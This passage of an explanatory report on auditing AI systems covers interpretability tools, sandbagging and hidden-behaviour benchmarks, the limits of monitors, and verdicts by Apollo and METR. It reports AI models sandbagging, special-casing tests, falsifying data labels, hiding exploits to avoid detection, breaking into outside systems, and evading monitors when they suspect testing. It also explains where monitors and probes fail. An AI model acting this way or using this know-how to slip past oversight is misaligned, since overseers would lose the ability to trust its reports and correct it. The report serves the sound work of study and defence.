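The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show whether better access, skill or luck explains it, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Lindsey and colleagues provide better evidence for the value of white-box access. They later traced circuits in the same model and found that a feature representing the supposed flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut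 the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. An auditor reading ordinary conversations would have had little reason to suspect that the objective was active in all of them.

The planted objective was probably easier to find than a real one would be. The model was trained on documents that explicitly described the flaws, so it had a distinct concept for the tools to detect, and Lindsey and colleagues knew what that concept was. An objective that emerges gradually from ordinary training may not form such a distinct concept. The game also lacked models that were designed to look suspicious but had no hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would wrongly accuse a model.

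### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the search as often as researchers like. The benchmark has 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time.

With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They slightly reduced success on the models trained most strongly against confessing, where an auditor would most want them to work. Adjusting a model's activations to make it more honest gave worse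 results than leaving them unchanged, partly because the model then admitted to faults it did not have.

One of the 14 behaviours is the delivery agent's shortcut of writing the expected test results into the code. A sparse autoencoder provided a useful clue by finding features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue, so these results reflect Haiku's ability as an investigator as well as the quality of the tools.

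White-box tools should help most when a model doesn't explain its decisions. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark, compares models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much small changes in each part of the input would affect the output, stood out. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that black-box audits of medical models with planted biases succeeded more often when the models put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. All three white-box tools it tested helped to find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

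These benchmarks use planted behaviours, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behaviour that arose naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model wrongly described the range of numbers that a short function could return in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's familiar parameter names, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, since it made the error only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

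Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI model many such cases and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered it.

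An auditor who can run the model can make a change and observe its effect instead of having to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations do this 5 to 15 times per case and cost only a dollar or two each. If a white-box tool suggests that the delivery agent copied the expected charges, the auditor can check with a hint test.

### Ten ways to look for sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team trained one model, Cedar, to underperform on many tests and another, Oak, to underperform only on hacking exercises. The red team also added three innocent models, two of which had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

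After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the blue team was right about only one of the five models. It suspected all three innocent models and recommended only Cedar for use, which was one of the two guilty ones. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it was right about two. The researchers tested three further methods after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Result |
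|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar and made innocent models look suspicious |
| Prompting for better performance | Innocent models often improved as much as sandbagging ones |
| Having the model write the user's side | Did not distinguish sandbagging models from innocent ones |
| Deception probes | Detected Cedar, but missed Oak and raised false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | About as useful as deception probes |
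| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Sandbagging models improved slightly more on average, but too inconsistently to rely on |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Found some suspicious features, but might not have won the game |
| Training on one correct example of the same test | Restored both models' performance, but also improved some innocent models |
| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
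| Training the model not to refuse requests | Did not improve any model's performance |

The probes were the best evidence the blue team had before it could train the models. Their scores were higher on Cedar than on a trusted model across many tests, but the team gave them little weight because it could not confirm that they were detecting deception. This caution was justified with Oak, where the probe's score did not rise when the team openly told the model to underperform. The team therefore disregarded that probe.

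Training on a single correct example was the most effective method overall. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on them by 35 percentage points. But the same kind of training also raised the science score of one model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points. So if a copy of the delivery agent can find the pricing fault after a little training, the auditor can't conclude that the agent was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

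The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about when to do it. A model that decides for itself to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning or activations, or it might resist attempts to restore its performance. The researchers had few models and only one blue team, so they do not give error rates for any of the methods.

### Translating activity into text

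Natural language autoencoders are among the most widely used of the newer tools for audits before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the two activations as similar as possible by minimising

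loss = 1 − cos(ĥ, h)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match.

The descriptions have pointed to things that models did not write. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two later cases. During its training, Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had written, and the descriptions characterised this as an attempt to avoid detection.

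Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompts. These checks matter because nothing in the training rewards a description for being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation while giving a false account of what it does. For example, the verbaliser might write "hiding the truth from the user" whenever the agent mentions an order number. If the reconstructor learned that the phrase stood for an order number, it could rebuild the activation accurately, and the description would score highly. Bazzani and Mossing point out that the verbaliser could also score well by repeating the text the model had just read.

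Even the similarity score needs interpretation, because unrelated activations may be fairly similar. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adjusts for this:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and activations they do not belong to. With a floor of 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The paper judges each claim in a description separately, and an auditor should do the same, since one vivid false claim can sit among several true ones.

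Bazzani and Mossing tested how useful the descriptions are for auditing Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In the test most similar to the delivery agent's false report, they gave the model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. The model sometimes invented a result without telling the user. Some descriptions of its activations at those points included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as invented. The test results varied so much between training runs of the autoencoder that the researchers did not use them to compare versions.

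They also tested whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of their design changes helped. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. On two other tests, one about unwritten steps in mathematics, performance rose and then fell with further training, even as the reconstructed activations kept getting more accurate. A developer that reports only a reconstruction score could therefore show progress while the tool becomes less useful to an auditor.

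False claims are common, but Bazzani and Mossing reduced them by adding a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check only claims that the surrounding text confirmed or contradicted. Such a judge usually can't check a claim that the delivery agent wanted to hide its shortcut, which is the kind of claim an auditor most needs to verify.

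On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed direction partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

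### Whether internal activity can mislead

Auditors can be misled when they examine a model's activations, just as they can when they read its text. The activations produce everything the model writes, so a plan that affects its behaviour must leave some trace in them. But auditors read a score, a label or a description of that trace, and any of these can be wrong.

A probe responds to whatever distinguishes the deceptive examples from the honest ones in its training data, which may only correlate with deception. In the sandbagging game, deception probes reacted strongly to double negatives in text from a model that was not sandbagging. The blue team could see this but had no clean way to correct for it.

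Feature labels are also interpretations. Taylor and colleagues looked at the original Llama 3.3 model, which they had not trained to sandbag. Its most active feature during the tests had a label about explaining why the model could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor could easily have taken this as a sign that the model was withholding effort.

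The auditor also has to decide what counts as a normal score. When the blue team compared its probe's scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, one innocent model looked suspicious. The difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set.

To calibrate a probe for the delivery agent, an auditor needs reports known to be deceptive and reports known to be honest. They can collect these by running the repair many times and checking each result with a changed test order. But the deceptive runs will also contain the three order numbers, so the probe may learn to detect those instead of deception. The auditor should therefore add runs in which the shop openly asks for special prices on three orders. If the probe flags 90 of 100 deceptive reports, 5 of 100 reports of real repairs and 70 of 100 reports about the special prices, it has mostly learned to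 recognise order numbers.

Runs in which the agent accidentally tests the wrong file and sincerely reports success are useful too. If the probe scores those reports as highly as the deceptive ones, it may be detecting false statements or failed repairs, but it isn't detecting deception.

Calibration can also go out of date. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which training against internal detectors taught models to evade them, and they barred their red team from training models this way. An auditor should ask whether the developer has used probes or activity-to-text tools to reward or select models, and should keep the probes built for the audit out of later training.

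## Deciding what an audit report may conclude

After testing, the auditor has to turn the results into statements that other people will rely on. Often the tests have found no misbehaviour, and what that means depends on how likely they were to find any that was there.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that before reading the record of a run, an auditor puts the chance that the system misbehaved at 5 per cent. The auditor's monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest runs, and it does not flag this one. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system misbehaved anyway:

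P(misbehaved | clean) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of misbehavior before reading, c is the catch rate (the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags) and f is the false alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all runs in which the system misbehaves and the monitor misses it. The denominator adds the honest runs that the monitor clears.

| Catch rate | Misbehaving runs cleared | Honest runs cleared | Chance of misbehaviour after a clean record |
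|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 90.25% | 2.7% |
| 11% | 4.45% | 90.25% | 4.7% |

With a catch rate of 11 per cent, reading the record barely changes the auditor's estimate. The false alarm rate has little effect on the results for unflagged runs, but it matters a great deal when the monitor flags a run. Even with a catch rate of 95 per cent, only half of the flagged runs would involve misbehaviour.

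The 5 per cent is a judgement, perhaps based on how often an earlier version of the system misbehaved. Readers may disagree with it, so an audit report should state the catch rate and the false alarm rate so that they can substitute their own figure.

### Why the catch rate may not hold in use

To measure a catch rate, an auditor needs known cases of misbehaviour, usually ones that someone planted or already found. The cases nobody has found may be harder to catch. When UK AISI looked for cheating in its own evaluations, it tested its monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, but it still describes its counts as lower bounds.

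The monitor also has to receive the right transcripts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some transcripts, including one or more that recorded a fourth incident. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR. An auditor can allow for such gaps by multiplying the monitor's catch rate by the share of relevant runs it read. A monitor that reads 60 per cent of the runs and catches 95 per cent of the cases in them has an overall catch rate of 57 per cent.

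Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that search. The two stages together found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the catch rate is above 47 per cent (0.05^(1/4)). The four incidents may also have been easier to find than average, since earlier searches had already found them.

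A monitor in daily use may be less sensitive than the one in the test. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to carry out covert sabotage in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems. A specialised monitor with access to the whole run caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's working system must also select which alerts justify paging the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering an alert of the highest priority.

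The system may also behave differently when it is tested. If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose questions the model saw in training. The model may have behaved well because it was being tested, or carelessly because it thought nothing real was at stake.

### Checks that share a weakness

Adding a second monitor might make up for a mediocre one if their misses are independent. In that case, two monitors that each miss 20 per cent of cases would together miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2).

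But suppose the system writes nothing about its plan in 15 per cent of misbehaving runs, and both monitors miss all of these because both rely on the reasoning. In the other 85 per cent, each monitor misses about 6 per cent of cases, which gives the same overall miss rate of 20 per cent. Together they now miss

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153

or about 15 per cent of cases. Starting again from a 5 per cent chance of misbehaviour and a 5 per cent false alarm rate for each monitor, a clean result from one monitor lowers the chance to 1.1 per cent. A clean result from a second, independent monitor would lower it to 0.2 per cent, but a second monitor with the same blind spot lowers it only to 0.9 per cent. Any number of further monitors of this kind would still miss the 15 per cent.

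Tests by separate organisations can share a weakness in the same way. Before Astra's release, AISI found no instances of the model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, and Apollo Research found very little falsification of data. Both organisations used simulations, so if Astra behaved well because it recognised them as simulations, both results are too favourable.

Evidence from real use has different weaknesses, so it can add more. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without incident. This evidence depends on someone noticing incidents. The fourth break-in that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. It happened during a test, so it does not contradict METR's point about public use.

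### Apollo's verdict on GPT-6 Astra

Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and could see its chain of thought on two of those days. In one of six simulated environments, Astra helped with research on the welfare of AI models and had an opportunity to falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

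Apollo nevertheless declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether its aims match those its developers intended. It cited the short testing period and Astra's frequent remarks that it was being tested. Astra made such remarks in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra made them in 50.6 per cent of samples.

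Astra's written suspicions can't by themselves explain its low rate of falsification. If Astra suspected a test in half of the runs and never falsified labels in those, its rate in the other half would still be only about 0.3 per cent. For Astra to have falsified labels at Sol's rate in the runs where Astra suspected nothing, it would need to have suspected a test in about 99.5 per cent of runs and left this out of its written reasoning in many of them. That seems unlikely, although a model that can do so much without written reasoning could do it.

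The results are therefore good evidence that Astra falsifies labels less often than Sol in this environment. Apollo was right to conclude no more than that, because one environment covers few of the ways a model could deceive people. The 17 falsifications are also findings in themselves. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims or withheld corrections.

Apollo Research's July verdict, according to its *Scheming research*, was that it had found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, than the models it was compared with. How reassuring this is depends on how much risk those models pose. The verdict is also consistent with the later test, in which Sol falsified labels in more than a third of the runs, because false labels in a simulated study are far from a catastrophe.

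### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and is unknown to Anthropic.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they credited this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".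 Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These conclusions are consistent, because a model must be both inclined and able to cause a catastrophe before it would do so. An auditor who is confident that the model lacks the ability can call the risk low without knowing whether it is honest. But that conclusion holds only until the model's abilities improve, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and inclinations among the limitations of its argument.

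Anthropic supports its claim about unknown misalignment with four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones. These two probably depend heavily on how models behaved while Anthropic was studying them, so evaluation awareness would weaken both arguments.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the review under a heading that mentions both METR's doubts about the method and its agreement that the risk is low. A press release could easily leave out the doubts, so an auditor should put the reason for a verdict in the same sentence as the verdict.

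### How long a verdict lasts

An audit can also go out of date because the methods behind it stop working. *Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode without intervention, and identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, today's systems mostly store their memories as text, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers or keep changing their own weights during use. White-box methods and honesty training are promising, but not yet mature enough to compensate.

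In a personal note on the report, Taylor (2026) calls present oversight "Not great, not terrible", but thinks it may be much easier now than it will be later. The note also lists questions on which the experts disagreed:

- whether models that reason in their activations will replace those that reason in text, which would leave auditors with no chain of thought to read;
- how far models will use concepts that people don't have, and how much this would matter, since a translation of internal activity into words could then mislead;
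- whether a model's behaviour when offered a planted opportunity to misbehave is meaningful evidence;
- whether models trained to be open with overseers will stay open in real use, or will only learn to appear so in training.

The dispute about planted opportunities affects existing verdicts the most. In OpenAI's test on very difficult hacking tasks, Sol attacked a planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. An auditor who doubts evidence from planted opportunities would give little weight to that difference or to much of Apollo's work.

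Auditors should therefore list in their report the properties they relied on and the changes or findings that would make the report invalid. For the delivery agent, such changes or findings might include a new model version, a new form of memory, or evidence that the agent can falsify sales records without writing out its reasoning.

### Statements an auditor can sign

| Statement | Evidence needed | Example for the delivery agent |
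|---|---|---|
| We found misbehaviour | One confirmed case in a genuine record; to call it deception, also evidence that the false belief served the system's aim | A changed test order gets the wrong charge, and the reasoning includes a plan to hide this from the shop |
| These tests found none | A full account of the tests, the access and the runs they covered | The monitor flagged none of 300 repairs, and the auditor had the raw reasoning for all of them |
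| These tests would have found it | A catch rate from similar known cases, and good reason to think the system behaves the same way outside tests | The monitor caught 95 of 100 known shortcuts, and the agent takes the shortcut equally often in tests and in the shop's real work |
| The system is not deceptive | Evidence about every kind of deception in every situation, including those nobody has thought to test | None that an auditor could collect today |

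An audit report needs more than a monitor's flag to conclude that a system misbehaved, because half of all flags could be false even with a very good monitor. Once an auditor has confirmed a case by other means, the monitor's error rates don't affect that finding, but the finding doesn't show how often the system misbehaves.

An auditor can safely say that these tests found nothing, as long as the report describes them fully. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports, quoting the system card, that during AISI's evaluations the interface for ordinary users failed to supply up to 80 per cent of reasoning summaries on long simulated hacking runs. The description should include this, because writing only "we read the reasoning summaries" would mislead readers about how much there was to read.

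The auditor should also describe evidence that could support a different conclusion. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra argues that when evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can more easily tell which evaluators are competent, and companies have more trouble getting away with choosing overly friendly ones.

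To say that the tests would have found misbehaviour, an auditor has to specify what kind and how frequent. If the system misbehaves in a share q of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qc)

For a shortcut that the agent takes in 1 per cent of repairs, a monitor with a catch rate of 95 per cent needs about 314 runs, and one with a catch rate of 11 per cent needs about 2,700. Both figures assume that the monitor's chance of catching the shortcut in one run doesn't depend on whether it caught it in others. If the monitor accepts the agent's excuse about special prices every time, more runs won't help.

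No auditor should sign a statement that a language model is not deceptive. An auditor can instead offer the customer a narrower assurance, for instance that the audit would probably have caught the agent if it had special-cased more than 1 per cent of repairs like those audited.

### What a bad finding changes

OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability but still released the model, giving several reasons. The most worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade monitors. Astra complied with safety and security restrictions more often than Sol did, and on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI regards a model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It also extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of Astra with tools.

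In the earlier formula, the share of runs in which a system misbehaves undetected is p(1 − c). If the share of cases that the monitor misses triples, misbehaviour must therefore fall by at least two-thirds to offset this. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 5 per cent of runs and the monitor caught 80 per cent of these cases. Sol would then misbehave undetected in 1 per cent of runs. If Astra misbehaved half as often but the monitor missed 60 per cent of cases instead of 20, the figure would be 1.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of this kind.

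Critics doubt the evidence that misbehaviour has become rarer. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. OpenAI can answer that it built several of its tests after Astra's training finished. But it used a monitor to flag misbehaviour in simulated coding work based on the model's reasoning, so flags may have fallen partly because Astra is harder to monitor.

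AISI found that in simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but users can't be expected to anticipate every action they need to forbid.

Some OpenAI staff are worried. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak wrote that monitoring the chain of thought is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote a day before the release announcement that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Micah Carroll called for companies to agree on limits for monitorability, so that none gains an advantage by letting it fall.

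Without such limits, a developer can decide what a bad result means after seeing it. Developers can also weaken limits they set for themselves. Mowshowitz lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's latest safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

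An auditor can't impose a limit, but can ask the developer before testing starts what it will do if, say, the catch rate falls below 80 per cent. The auditor can then print the answer beside the result in the audit report. The delivery shop can act on a bad finding without waiting for the developer, by keeping the agent's code away from customers until the code charges correctly for a set of orders the agent has never seen.
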